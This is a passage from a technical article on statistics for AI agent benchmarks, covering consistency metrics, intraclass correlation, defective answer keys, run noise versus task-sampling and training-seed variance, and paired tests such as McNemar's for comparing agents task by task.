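Small numbers of trials inflate it as well. Five trials of a task with p = 0.5 can come out in 32 equally likely orders. In 2 of them all five verdicts agree, and the observed pass rate gives a score of 1. In 10 of them four agree, for a score of 0.36, and in the other 20 three agree, for a score of 0.04. The average is 0.2, when the true value is 0. With n trials per task, the correction is

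(n × score − 1) / (n − 1),

so a score of 0.80 from five trials becomes 0.75, and 0.20 becomes 0.

Outcome consistency scores should be reported with the number of trials, as the dashboard page for GPT-5.2 illustrates. It lists 60.3% accuracy and an outcome consistency of 0.795 on the 26 airline tasks. Those figures fit three trials per task, with 47 passes in 78 trials, the same verdict all three times on 20 tasks and a split verdict on 6. The correction for three trials lowers 0.795 to 0.69. With five trials, the same agent would have scored about 0.75 before correction, so ranking agents by uncorrected scores favours those with fewer trials.

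Older outcome consistency figures need more care. In the final version of their paper, Rabanser and colleagues thank four readers for finding a mistake in how their February 2026 preprint calculated this measure. The preprint divided the sample variance on each task by the observed p(1 − p) instead of by 0.25. For pass-or-fail results, this ratio is the same for every task with at least one pass and one fail. With five trials, it is 1.25 whether the agent passed once or four times. The formula could therefore only distinguish tasks where every trial had the same result from tasks with mixed results.

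The effect is visible on Princeton University's *Benchmark* page for all 50 airline tasks, where each outcome score is exactly the share of tasks that an agent either passed in every trial or failed in every trial. The least accurate of the 13 agents passed 21.3% of trials and had the highest outcome score, 0.72. It failed most tasks in every trial, and it also seems to have had fewer trials per task, which makes identical results more likely. Its accuracy fits 32 passes in 150 trials, or three trials per task, while the other twelve accuracies fit five per task. Three tosses of a fair coin all agree 25% of the time, while five tosses all agree only 6% of the time.

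### Different paths and different bills

Two trials of a task can get the same verdict even when the agent took different actions. Rabanser and colleagues compare the actions in every pair of trials in two ways. The first measure compares how often each type of action occurs, and is 1 minus the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the two sets of frequencies. This divergence is 0 when the frequencies are identical and reaches its maximum when the trials have no type of action in common. The second measure compares the order of the actions. It counts the insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one sequence into the other, divides by the length of the longer sequence and subtracts the result from 1. Suppose an agent checks the stock, charges the card and ships the goods in one trial, but charges the card before checking the stock in the next. The frequency score is 1, but the order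 score is 0.33 because two of the three actions have to be substituted.

The order of actions can matter even when both trials pass, because an interruption after the first step leaves a customer charged for goods that may not exist. On Princeton University's *Benchmark* page for the 26 clean airline tasks, the agents score 0.82 to 0.89 on action frequencies and 0.70 to 0.79 on action order. The paper interprets this as a weakness in planning, since agents choose similar actions but vary when they take them. However, with these formulas the frequency score can't be lower than the order score, because sequences that need few edits to match must also contain similar actions. Only the size of the gap could be evidence of a weakness in planning, and judging that would require a comparison, for instance with people doing the same tasks.

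Both scores also count every action equally. *SABER* (Cuadron, Yu and colleagues, 2025) separates actions that change something, such as cancelling a booking, from actions that only look something up. When Claude Sonnet 4 worked on the airline tasks, each extra or missing change, relative to a reference solution, was associated with a 96% drop in the odds of success, compared with 19% for each extra or missing lookup. The gap is partly due to the benchmark, which grades the final state of the database. Still, changes made up less than a fifth of all steps, so differences in harmless lookups can dominate a trajectory score. An auditor would learn more from the consistency of the changes alone.

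Resource consistency measures how much cost, time and the number of calls vary across trials. The coefficient of variation for each is its standard deviation divided by its mean, and the score is e raised to the negative of the average coefficient. Only successful trials count, because attempts abandoned early would otherwise look efficient. The agents on the clean airline tasks score between 0.77 and 0.85, so their resource use typically varies by 16% to 26% around the mean. Scores on GAIA are noticeably lower, since an open web search can take few steps or many.

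### Intraclass correlation

Another way to take accuracy out of the comparison comes from psychology and medicine, where researchers use the intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC) to check whether repeated measurements of the same patients agree. Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025), in *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, apply it to agents. The ICC is the share of the total variance in the results that lies between tasks and not between trials of the same task:

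ICC = variance of p across tasks / (variance of p across tasks + mean of p(1 − p)).

In terms of the earlier metrics, the ICC is (pass^2 − (pass^1)²) / (pass^1 × (1 − pass^1)). It is 1 when repeated trials of the same task always get the same verdict, and 0 when all tasks have the same success probability p. If every trial of every task gets the same verdict, the ICC is undefined because the denominator is zero.

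The table applies the measures to five imaginary agents.

| Agent | pass^1 | pass^5 | Outcome consistency | ICC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always passes the same 60% of tasks | 60% | 60% | 1 | 1 |
| p = 0.9 on every task | 90% | 59% | 0.64 | 0 |
| p = 0.9 on half the tasks, 0 on the rest | 45% | 30% | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| p = 0.1 on every task | 10% | 0.001% | 0.64 | 0 |
| Always fails | 0% | 0% | 1 | undefined |

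The second and third rows could describe one agent on two benchmarks. Adding one impossible task for every possible one raises its ICC from 0 to 0.82, although its behaviour on the original tasks hasn't changed. An ICC therefore depends on the mix of tasks as well as the agent, so ICCs from different benchmarks are weak evidence of which agent is steadier.

Mustahsan and colleagues ran GPT-4o and GPT-5, both with web search, 64 times on each GAIA question. GPT-4o's intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC) was 0.56 on the easiest level, 0.66 on the middle one and 0.30 on the hardest, compared with 0.77, 0.75 and 0.63 for GPT-5. On the hardest level, accuracy rose from 6.6% with GPT-4o to 44.2% with GPT-5, and they take the higher ICC as a sign that the newer model is also more consistent.

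Outcome consistency ranks the two models the other way. The published variances imply a mean p(1 − p) of about 0.044 for GPT-4o on the hardest level and 0.094 for GPT-5, which gives outcome consistencies of about 0.83 and 0.62. The result changes between two trials on about 19% of these questions for GPT-5 and about 9% for GPT-4o, whose rate is low mostly because it nearly always fails. But dividing pass^2 by pass^1 shows that after one success, GPT-5 succeeds again on the same question about 79% of the time, compared with about a third of the time for GPT-4o. That comparison is the useful one for someone who needs the agent to repeat an earlier success.

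The results were different on 50 questions sampled from FRAMES, a benchmark whose questions require facts from several documents. GPT-5 had higher accuracy than GPT-4o with search (77.3% against 63.5%), but a lower ICC (0.50 against 0.74) and lower outcome consistency (about 0.64 against 0.75). Its pass^2 was still higher, about 68% against 57%, because its greater accuracy outweighed its lower consistency, so pass^2 alone would not have shown that GPT-5 was less consistent.

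The study advises developers who replace one component agent with another to trust a gain in accuracy only if the ICC also improves. That rule is too strict. Replacing the first agent in the table with the second raises accuracy by 30 points and leaves pass^5 almost unchanged, but the ICC falls from 1 to 0. The second agent would still be better for almost all users, though worse for someone who sends only requests that the first agent never fails.

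The published ICCs are also too high when trials are few. On the hardest GAIA level, GPT-4o's ICC fell from 0.43 with two trials per question to 0.30 with 64, and GPT-5's fell from 0.69 to 0.63. The study's estimator treats the variance of the observed pass rates as the variance between tasks, but that variance also includes trial noise, equal to the within-task variance divided by the number of trials. For GPT-5 with two trials, this noise alone is enough to raise the estimate to the reported 0.69. Subtracting it from the between-task variance largely removes the distortion without more trials. The study recommends at least 32 trials for difficult questions, but some of those are needed only because its estimator doesn't make this subtraction.

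### Defective tasks

All these measures rely on the grader being right. Rabanser and colleagues dropped 24 of the 50 airline tasks because of an audit by Cuadron and colleagues. In one airline task, the policy allowed compensation for a delay only after a change or cancellation. The customer wanted neither, but the answer key required the agent to issue a $150 certificate. In the retail half of τ-bench, some customers asked to pay "with the credit card" when they had several on file.

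A wrong key and an ambiguous request distort the measures differently. Suppose an agent correctly refuses the certificate in nine trials out of ten. With the wrong key, the benchmark's p is 0.1 instead of 0.9, so the task's contribution to pass^5 falls from 59% to almost nothing. Outcome consistency stays at 0.64, because swapping passes and fails doesn't affect it. With the ambiguous request, an agent that picks one of two cards at random has p = 0.5 and an outcome consistency of 0, although the fault lies in the instruction. Wrong keys can even raise the ICC, because tasks that an agent always fails add to the variance between tasks, as the impossible ones did in the table.

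The two dashboard pages show the combined effect under the preprint's formula. Across the 13 agents, average accuracy is 44% on all 50 tasks and 62% on the 26 clean ones, while the average share of tasks with a unanimous verdict is 52% on both. Agents consistently failed a smaller share of the clean tasks and consistently passed a larger share, so a measure that ignores whether the verdict is pass or fail hardly changed. If both pages draw on the same trials, the agent with three trials per task failed 18 of the 24 defective tasks every time, and each of these counted as perfect consistency. In their published comparison, Rabanser and colleagues also found that dropping the defective tasks raised accuracy and predictability for almost all agents but didn't reliably improve consistency. Predictability rose because wrong answer keys had made confident, correct agents look overconfident.

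### Rephrased requests and failing tools

Even with a perfect answer key, repeating a task only measures how an agent performs when the task stays the same. Suppose an agent always succeeds with nine out of ten ways of phrasing a request and always fails with the tenth. If the benchmark uses one of the nine, pass^8 is 100%. But eight customers who each choose their own words will all get what they asked for only 43% of the time. The simulated customer in τ-bench varies the wording only a little, and its tools always work.

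Rabanser and colleagues test such changes separately. They had GPT-4o write five versions of each request with typos, abbreviations and sentence fragments, changed the format of the data that tools return, and made tool calls fail. Each robustness score is the accuracy under the change divided by the normal accuracy, capped at 1. Most models scored close to 1 on tool failures and format changes, but rewording the requests lowered accuracy considerably for some models.

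The good results on faults may be partly due to a mild test. The software injects a fault into 20% of calls, but according to the published pseudocode it then retries the call up to three times, with a 30%, 50% and 70% chance of recovery, so the agent would receive an error on only about 2% of calls. The rewording results are noisy on the airline tasks. GPT-5.2's score of 0.87 there corresponds to a fall in accuracy from 60% to about 53%, or two tasks in 26, and the noise in a single run of this agent is about 5 points. Capping scores at 1 also adds a small downward bias. If rewording doesn't affect an agent, its uncapped score will by chance be above 1 about as often as below, and the cap lowers only the high scores, so the average ends up below 1.

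*ReliabilityBench* (Gupta, 2025) combines these changes with repeated trials in one measure, R(k, ε, λ), which is pass^k averaged over tasks, with requests reworded at strength ε and tool faults at intensity λ. One task is to book the cheapest flight from London to Paris for a passenger named Bob. A reworded version may use synonyms, reorder the conditions, or add irrelevant details and corrections. The agent passes if Bob ends up with a confirmed seat on the $300 flight rather than the $500 one, regardless of the wording or the steps the agent takes. The tool faults include time-outs, rate-limit errors, and incomplete data.

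The experiment was small, with 20 tasks, two older models (Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o), two scaffolds and two trials per condition. Gemini's pass rate fell from 96.88% with the original wording to 88.12% with the stronger rewording. One of the paper's charts labels these rates as pass^2, but they match 155 and 141 passes out of 160 single trials, and neither corresponds to a whole number of the 80 pairs those trials form. The increase from 5 failures to 19 is more than run-to-run variance would plausibly produce, so the rewording made these tasks harder.

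The evidence for the finer comparisons is weaker, because chance could easily explain the differences. Gupta concludes that ReAct, a simple scaffold that alternates reasoning and action, withstands stress better than Reflexion, which adds a step of self-criticism. Under the stronger rewording, ReAct passed 72 of 80 trials and Reflexion passed 69. Refusals for too many requests appeared to be the most harmful fault, with 75 passes in 80 trials, compared with 79 for time-outs.

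The definition of R also keeps the wording fixed across the k trials. The agent that fails with one wording in ten always passes or always fails on a given wording, so its R would average 90% over many rewordings at any k. The chance that it succeeds for all of eight customers who each word the request differently is 43%. To measure that, a tester has to draw a new wording for every trial.

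## Does a result hold for these tasks, for new tasks, or for a retrained agent?

Besides rewording the requests, a tester can draw new tasks or retrain the agent. Suppose a team retrains its coding agent with a new method, and the score on SWE-bench Verified rises from 35% to 38%. The team could claim that the new agent is better on these 500 tasks, that it is better on tasks of this kind, or that the new method produces better agents.

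To check the claim about these 500 tasks, the team would repeat the trials with the same two agents and the same tasks, so only run noise could change the result. To check the claim about tasks of this kind, it would also need 500 new tasks collected in the same way. Their mix of easy and hard tasks would differ slightly, which adds task-sampling noise. To check the claim about the method, the team would have to repeat the training. Even with the same data and settings, retraining produces an agent with somewhat different success probabilities, a difference called training variance.

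How broadly a result needs to hold depends on how it will be used. A company whose agent works through the same list of checks every night only needs the result to hold for those tasks. A company choosing between two finished agents for next year's bug reports needs it to hold for new, similar tasks, but can ignore training variance because it will deploy one of the agents it tested. A researcher recommending a training method also has to account for training variance, since everyone who follows the advice will train a new agent.

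*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), published by the US standards institute NIST, distinguishes benchmark accuracy from generalized accuracy. Benchmark accuracy is performance on the questions in a benchmark, while generalized accuracy is performance on the wider set of similar questions. The researchers analysed 22 language models on three benchmarks. According to NIST's summary, *New Report*, two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy, because the error bars for generalized accuracy are wider.

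### How much noise repeated trials can remove

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the tasks in a benchmark as a random draw from an infinite, unseen population. Chance then enters a result twice. The draw of the task determines the success probability p, and the trial determines whether the agent passes. The law of total variance adds up the two effects. For a score from N tasks with K trials each,

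variance of the score = (variance of p across tasks + mean of p(1 − p) / K) / N.

The variance of p produces task-sampling noise, and the mean of p(1 − p) produces run noise. Adding tasks reduces both, but adding trials reduces only run noise.

In Miller's example, task difficulty varies so that every p between 0 and 1 is equally common. The mean of p is then 1/2 and the mean of p² is 1/3, so the variance of p is 1/3 − 1/4 = 1/12 and the mean of p(1 − p) is 1/2 − 1/3 = 1/6. With one trial per task, the total variance is 1/12 + 1/6 = 1/4. Run noise accounts for two thirds of it, which is the most that repeated trials can remove. The last column of the table gives the standard error of the score on a benchmark of 500 such tasks.

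| Trials per task | Variance before dividing by N | Reduction | Standard error, 500 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.250 | – | 2.2 points |
| 2 | 0.167 | 33% | 1.8 points |
| 4 | 0.125 | 50% | 1.6 points |
| 6 | 0.111 | 56% | 1.5 points |
| Unlimited | 0.083 | 67% | 1.3 points |

The coding agent at 35% is a more realistic case. If its mean p(1 − p) is 0.11, as in the earlier example based on Bjarnason and colleagues' runs, the variance of p is 0.35 × 0.65 − 0.11 = 0.1175. One run over 500 tasks then has run noise of 1.5 points, but its standard error as an estimate of performance on tasks of this kind is 2.1 points. Averaging ten runs reduces the run noise to 0.5 points, but the standard error only to 1.6.

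With one trial per task, the standard error is √(0.35 × 0.65 / 500) regardless of how much variance comes from differences between tasks and how much from differences between trials of the same task. A reader can therefore calculate it from the published score and the number of tasks. Measuring the split takes at least two trials per task, and the split can differ between groups of questions with the same average score. In NIST's example from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of reasoning questions, the tested models averaged about 83% both on word problems about simple tables and on judging whether logical statements are valid. Their results on any one table question were more consistent, but the table questions differed more from each other. Extra trials would therefore reduce the standard error more for the logic score, while extra questions would reduce it more for the table score.

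Lowering the temperature doesn't remove this limit. Miller considers true-or-false questions of uniformly distributed difficulty, which the model answers with a single token at temperature 1. At temperature 0, the model always gives its more likely answer, so every success probability p above one half becomes 1 and every p below one half becomes 0. This removes the run-to-run noise but triples the variance of p from 1/12 to 1/4. The total variance of a single trial stays the same, and repeated trials can no longer reduce any of it.

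Generalizing to new tasks requires assuming a population that the benchmark represents, because nobody draws benchmark tasks at random from a complete list. Developers collect tasks where they can find them and keep those that pass their checks. The population can therefore include only tasks that the same procedure would have produced, so an error bar for SWE-bench Verified doesn't cover an agent's performance on a company's private code.

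### Trials of one task are not extra tasks

Treating ten trials on each of 100 tasks as 1,000 independent observations understates the standard error. If the tasks' success rates are spread uniformly between 0 and 1, the correct standard error is √((1/12 + 1/60) / 100), or 3.2 points, but the pooled calculation gives √(0.25 / 1000), or 1.6 points. With a fully deterministic agent, nine of the ten trials on each task only repeat the first result, yet pooling them would shrink the error bar by a factor of more than three.

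Pooling fails because all ten results for a task depend on the same p. If the task is easy for the agent, most of its results lie above the benchmark average, so their deviations add up instead of cancelling out. The simplest remedy is to average each task's trials and treat the 100 averages as the data.

Clustered standard errors, a technique from the social sciences, do the same in a more general form. A cluster is a group of results that may be related, such as all trials of one task. For n results s with mean m and an ordinary standard error SE,

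clustered SE = √( SE² + [sum of (sᵢ − m)(sⱼ − m)] / n² ),

where the sum covers every ordered pair of different results in the same cluster. Two results on the same side of the mean have a positive product, which raises the error. If the results in a cluster are unrelated, the products cancel out on average and the ordinary standard error remains. If they are identical, each cluster counts as a single observation. When every task has the same number of trials, this formula agrees with averaging by task.

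Software can also do the calculation by resampling. *evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026) describes a Python library that repeatedly draws whole tasks, with all their trials, and measures how much the average score changes between draws.

Tasks can form clusters too. DROP, a reading test, has 9,622 questions about 588 passages. When Miller analysed results from Anthropic's models, the clustered standard error was 1.34 points and the ordinary one 0.44, so ignoring the clustering would have made the score look about three times as precise as it was. MGSM has 250 maths problems, each translated into several languages, and its clustered standard error was 1.9 times the ordinary one.

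Agent benchmarks have a similar structure. Many SWE-bench Verified tasks come from Django, and an agent that knows Django well will do better on all of them. A claim about new software projects should therefore treat each project as a cluster containing all its tasks and their trials. This works poorly when a benchmark has only a few projects, because there are then few independent observations. The 115 shop tasks in τ-bench all share one shop's database and policy, so they form a single cluster and can't be used to estimate how much scores would vary between shops.

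### Why run noise usually dominates a comparison

Most claims concern the difference between two agents, and when both attempt the same tasks, much of the task-sampling noise cancels out. If agent A passes a task with probability p_A and agent B with probability p_B, and each makes one trial per task, then

variance of the difference = (variance of p_A − p_B + mean of p_A(1 − p_A) + mean of p_B(1 − p_B)) / N.

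A task that is equally hard for both agents lowers both scores without changing the difference between them. But luck in A's trials is independent of luck in B's, so the variances from run noise add. If each agent's success probabilities are spread uniformly between 0 and 1 across tasks, the two run-noise terms total 1/3, while the variance of p_A − p_B is (1 − r)/6, where r is the correlation between the two agents' success probabilities. At r = 0.5, this variance is 1/12, so the standard error from run noise is twice that from task sampling. At r = 0.9, it is 4.5 times as large.

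*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025, revised 2026) measured the noise from task sampling and the noise from run to run. Wang compared every pair of models on each of many benchmarks, more than 100,000 pairs in all, using millions of results on individual questions. Separating the two noises takes several trials per question. On MATH500, a set of 500 maths problems, Wang had about 1,000 answers from each model to each problem, and the standard error from task sampling was typically less than half of the one from run noise. Run noise was larger on most benchmarks at ordinary temperatures of 0.7 to 1.

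Wang's explanation is that today's models learn from similar data with similar methods, so models with similar scores tend to find the same questions hard, while their answers still vary considerably from trial to trial. Neither pattern is guaranteed. On CRUXEval, which tests how well models understand short programs, run noise was larger than task-sampling noise at temperature 0.8 but smaller at temperature 0.2. The total noise was nearly the same at both temperatures, much as in Miller's true-or-false example.

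These estimates need the same correction for leftover run noise as Mustahsan and colleagues' intraclass correlations. With five trials per problem on MATH500, the uncorrected estimate of task-sampling noise was off by about 70%, even when Wang resampled the problems to simulate a 2,000-problem benchmark.

Wang found the total noise regular enough to offer a rule of thumb. For two agents with scores near s and one trial per task, the standard error of their difference is about √(s(1 − s) / N). The rule assumes that success probabilities follow a U-shaped beta distribution with parameters s and 1 − s, in which many tasks are nearly always passed or nearly always failed. The mean of p(1 − p) is then s(1 − s)/2. For an agent at 35% on 500 tasks, this predicts run noise of 1.5 points, and the two agents closest to that score in Bjarnason and colleagues' study, at their recommended temperatures,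 both had a standard deviation of 1.5. The theory fits GPT-6 Astra less well. It predicts about 1.5 points for Astra's 58.3% on Thinkingbox, well above the earlier ceiling of roughly 1.1, so the rule may overstate the standard error for unusually steady agents like Astra.

Run noise dominated most clearly when Wang compared two models, A and B, which were trained in separate runs from the same saved model and tested repeatedly on SWE-bench Verified during training. The standard error from task sampling was only about one sixth of that from run noise. Model B scored higher throughout, but an analysis that didn't pair the results by task couldn't distinguish the two models. Pairing the results gave a gap of 1.7 standard errors, which is weak evidence. When Wang averaged each task's results over five consecutive saved versions of each model, the gap rose to 3.5 standard errors.

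A six-to-one ratio of run noise to task-sampling noise predicts almost exactly that rise. The variances are then in the ratio 36 to 1, for a total of 37. Five trials per task cut the run-noise part to 7.2 and the total to 8.2, so the gap should grow by a factor of √(37/8.2) = 2.1, from 1.7 to 3.6 standard errors. With 36 trials, the standard error would fall to about a quarter of its original size. Beyond that, most of the remaining noise would come from task sampling, so further trials would help little.

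### When the spread between runs is enough

Many developers run an agent several times and publish the spread of its scores as the error bar. Wang objects that this spread measures only run-to-run noise, and therefore calls the confidence intervals in the original Terminal-Bench paper incorrect. Suppose two models answer 100 true-or-false questions with no randomness, and one gets 50 right and the other 52. Every repeat gives the same scores, so the spread is zero. But across new sets of 100 questions, each score would have a standard deviation of about five questions, so a two-question lead is weak evidence that one model is better.

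The spread between runs is enough to calculate the error bar when the claim covers only the tasks tested. Wang's examples of such task sets are a driving test with published questions and a list of important open problems. The spread between runs is also nearly enough when run noise is much larger than task-sampling noise. With one trial per task and a run-noise standard deviation six times that of task sampling, leaving out task-sampling noise shortens the error bar by just over 1%.

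That reason for leaving out task-sampling noise weakens as trials accumulate. After 36 trials per task in the same comparison, task-sampling noise equals run noise, and an error bar based on run noise alone is 29% too short. A team that averages many runs to get a small error bar therefore most needs to include task-sampling noise. The reason doesn't apply at all to a single agent's score, because task difficulty cancels out only when agents are compared. Even with one run, leaving out task-sampling noise would shrink the error bar for the agent at 35% from 2.1 points to 1.5.

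The spread of total scores is also an imprecise way to measure run noise. Wang simulated five runs over 100 tasks with p = 0.5 and estimated the noise both from the five total scores and from the results on each task. The estimate from individual tasks had a variance about 500 times smaller, so its typical error was about 22 times smaller. But it misses noise that affects many tasks in a run at once, such as a slow model server, so both estimates are useful.

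### Retraining the agent

Each of Wang's two SWE-bench curves came from a single training run. A gap of 3.5 standard errors is strong evidence that those particular models differ on tasks of this kind, but another training run with each method might reverse their order, because training also involves chance, for example in the order of the data. Developers control much of this randomness with a seed, a number that starts the random number generator. A training seed affects many tasks at once, unlike the chance variation in a single trial, so a longer benchmark doesn't average out its effect.

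Wang also compared models that differed only in their training seed. On the nq benchmark, more pairs differed significantly than chance would produce if the models were equally good, while on HellaSwag, fewer did. A significant difference between two such models may well be real, but the training method can't explain it, because both models were trained the same way.

Researchers in deep reinforcement learning, where a neural network learns by trial and error from rewards, encountered this problem years earlier. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters*, Henderson, Islam and colleagues (2017) trained one algorithm ten times to make a simulated robot run, changing only the random seed. They split the ten trainings into two groups of five and averaged the results in each group. The averages looked as if they came from different algorithms, with a p-value of 0.0016. (A p-value is the probability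 of a gap at least this large if there is no real difference.) There are 126 ways to divide ten trainings into two groups of five, and some will show a large gap by chance. The experiment therefore shows that seeds alone can produce what looks like a difference between algorithms, but not how often this happens.

In *How Many Random Seeds?*, Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer (2018) estimated how often statistical tests find a difference between identical algorithms. In their first example, five trainings of an algorithm outperformed five other trainings of the same code, with a p-value of 0.031. They also repeatedly divided 42 trainings of one algorithm at random into groups and compared them as if they came from different algorithms. With five trainings per group, a bootstrap test designed to have a 5% false-positive rate found a difference about 10% of the time. Welch's t-test, which allows for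 small samples, had a false-positive rate slightly above 5%. They recommend at least 20 trainings in a pilot study just to estimate the standard deviation.

*Let's Play Again* (2019) separated the variation between repeated tests of one trained model from the variation between training seeds. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2021), Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues reduced the variation between tests by scoring each trained agent over 100 episodes. They trained five algorithms 100 times each on 26 Atari games. Published work typically used 3 to 10 trainings, but a dependable median score across the games required closer to 50 to 100. They recommend publishing intervals instead of single numbers, and replacing the median with the interquartile mean, the average of the middle half of the scores, which varies less from one set of trainings to another.

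Studies of language models still often rely on one to three training runs. In *Outcome-Mass Alignment* (2026), which trains agents for tasks with many steps, each main result comes from one training run with seed 0. *DAGent* (2026) trains each of its research agents three times, with standard deviations below 1.6 points, and no single seed reversed the ranking of its two training methods. In *ParetoRSI-Gym* (2026), where AI agents train a small language model, standard deviations were mostly between one and three points but reached 6.9. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), the spread across three training runs with identical settings was larger than the effect of any change to the data or recipe that the study tested.

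Three trainings give only a rough idea of the variance. If results follow a bell curve, the 95% interval for the true standard deviation runs from about half to six times the estimate. *PRIOR* (2026) compares two starting points for training a model to use tools and reports standard deviations of 0.19 and 1.08 points from three trainings each. The 95% intervals for these, roughly 0.1 to 1.2 and 0.6 to 6.8 points, overlap. Three trainings can also agree by luck. In *CRAX* (2026), a set of reinforcement-learning benchmarks, two tasks had wider confidence intervals with 20 trainings than with three, because the first three happened to give similar results.

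The spread also has to be measured across separate training runs. In *What Broke & Why*, a practitioner's book on reinforcement learning for language models, Verma (2026) warns against replacing this measurement with the variation between checkpoints of one run, or with the error from a limited number of test questions. The results of Verma's own training runs had a standard deviation of about 5 points across seeds.

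Zeng, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *The Resolution Hypothesis*, apply the law of total variance to procedures that improve an agent by rewriting its prompts, stored notes or scaffold. Each time such a procedure starts again from scratch, it produces a different agent. Define an agent's true quality as its average score over unlimited runs of the benchmark. If σ is the run noise and τ is the standard deviation of true quality between the agents produced,

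variance of one agent's score in one run = τ² + σ².

A comparison of finished agents has to overcome only σ², but a comparison of procedures has to overcome both terms. If a team repeats the procedure M times and runs each resulting agent R times, the variance of the average score is

τ²/M + σ²/(M × R).

Re-testing the same agent increases R, which reduces only the σ² term. Suppose τ is 3 points and σ is 1.5. Testing one agent once estimates the procedure's average quality with a standard error of 3.4 points. Testing that agent 100 times lowers the error to 3.0 points, and further testing can't bring it below that. Testing ten agents once each lowers it to 1.1 points with a tenth of the test runs, but the team has to pay for ten training runs. A claim about new tasks also has task-sampling noise, which only more tasks will reduce.

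To estimate τ, the team subtracts the run noise left after averaging, σ²/R, from the variance of the agents' average scores. Zeng and colleagues found values from 0 to 12.3 points, depending on the procedure, model and benchmark. They kept the models' weights fixed and caution that reinforcement learning, which changes the weights, may behave differently. The size of τ may well differ there, but the formula applies to any procedure that a team can repeat independently.

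## How can per-task comparison tell removed failures from moved ones?

A retrained or redesigned agent can pass tasks that its predecessor failed and fail tasks that its predecessor passed. If 50 tasks change in each direction, the score stays the same, but anyone who relied on the 50 that now fail is worse off. Comparing the agents task by task reveals these changes. It also picks up many that are only run-to-run variation, because even an unchanged agent passes and fails different tasks when it repeats a benchmark.

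### Why pairing shrinks the error

Suppose an old agent and a new one each attempt the same 200 tasks once. The old agent passes 70 (35%) and the new one passes 86 (43%).

| | New agent passes | New agent fails |
|---|---|---|
| Old agent passes | 56 | 14 |
| Old agent fails | 30 | 100 |

The new agent has gained 30 tasks and lost 14, for a net gain of 16 tasks, or 8 points.

A reader who has only the two scores must treat them as if they came from two unrelated sets of tasks. The variances then add up, and the standard error of the difference is √((0.35 × 0.65 + 0.43 × 0.57) / 200), or 4.9 points. With the results for each task, the reader can subtract one agent's result from the other's first and average afterwards:

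variance of the difference = (variance of A's results + variance of B's results − 2 × covariance of A and B) / N.

The covariance is positive when both agents find the same tasks hard. For one trial per task, with G tasks gained and L lost, the formula becomes

standard error = √(G + L − (G − L)²/N) / N.

Here the paired standard error is √(44 − 256/200) / 200, or 3.3 points, so the same 8-point gain is 2.4 standard errors instead of 1.6. Wang gives a similar example for HumanEval, the 164 programming problems used to test Codex. For two typical models near 50%, the standard error is about 6 points without pairing and 4 with it, and averaging many answers to each problem lowers it to 1 or 2.

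Pairing results by task only works if both agents faced the same task. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) describes an experiment in which one agent would have received a modified copy of each code repository and the other the original. Jarmak rejected the pairing because the starting states differed, even though the task names matched.

### Three tests

McNemar's test, from 1947, asks whether an agent gained more tasks than it lost by more than luck would explain. If neither agent is better, each task whose verdict changed is as likely to be a gain as a loss, like a coin toss. The 156 tasks with the same verdict twice don't affect the result. The chance that 44 tosses split at least as unevenly as 30 to 14 is 0.023, which is the exact p-value. A common approximation is

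χ² = (|G − L| − 1)² / (G + L),

which gives 225/44 = 5.1 and a p-value of 0.024. *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable* (2026) follows the usual convention of switching to the exact calculation when fewer than 25 verdicts changed. *When LLMs get significantly worse* (2026) uses a one-sided version to check whether a modified model has deteriorated.

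Small counts can mislead in both directions. *Repairing LLM-Generated Specifications with Deterministic Diagnosis* (2026) illustrates the test with 8 fixes and 1 break among 20 problems, for which the exact p-value is 0.039. In *ChromaFlow* (2026), a changed agent lost 6 of 53 tasks and gained 4. The paper treats this as a sign of regression, but the p-value is 0.75. With fewer than six changed verdicts, the result can't reach the 5% level even if every change goes the same way.

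A statistically significant difference found by running each agent once can fail to repeat. *What Does a Harness Buy?* (Liu and Han, 2026) compared three scaffolds on 445 SWE-bench Verified tasks using the model DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. In the first run, the three scored within 0.2 points of one another. In the second, one scaffold scored 3.4 points below another, with a p-value of 0.024 after correction for testing several pairs. Over both runs together, the gap was 1.8 points and no longer significant.

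With several trials per task, the Wilcoxon signed-rank test can use the number of passes on each task. Suppose each task is run three times and six tasks change, by +3, +2, +2, +1, −1 and −1 passes. The test ranks the changes by size, ignoring their signs. The three changes of one pass share ranks 1 to 3, so each gets 2. The two changes of two passes get 4.5 each, and the change of three gets 6. The ranks of the gains add up to 17 and those of the losses to 4, whereas chance alone would give an average of 10.5 each. Of the 64 ways to assign plus and minus signs to these six changes, 14 produce a split at least this uneven, so the p-value is 0.22.

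A paired permutation test uses the differences themselves rather than their ranks. It randomly flips the sign of each task's difference, which is equivalent to swapping the two agents' labels on that task, and counts how often the total is at least as far from zero as the observed total. For the six tasks, the p-value is 18/64, or 0.28. With one trial per task, the test is identical to the exact McNemar test.

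All three tests measure the imbalance between gains and losses. If an agent gains 50 tasks and loses 50, they show no difference, whether the exchange was luck or a real trade. Detecting a trade requires comparing the total number of changed verdicts with the number that change when the old agent is rerun.

### What an unchanged agent gains and loses

The churn between two identical runs, on average twice the mean of p(1 − p), splits evenly into gains and losses. Over N tasks, two runs of an unchanged agent therefore gain on average

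N × mean of p(1 − p)

tasks and lose as many. With the value of 0.11 that fits Bjarnason and colleagues' runs, that means 55 gained and 55 lost on a benchmark of 500 tasks. The net change averages zero, with a standard deviation of √110, or about 10 tasks. A claim that a new agent has moved failures from some tasks to others must beat this baseline.

On 200 tasks, the baseline rate of 0.11 in each direction gives 22 gains and 22 losses, or 44 changed verdicts. The example with 30 gains and 14 losses has the same total. Only the split between gains and losses is unusual, so the result supports a net gain but gives no reason to think that the new agent broke 14 tasks.

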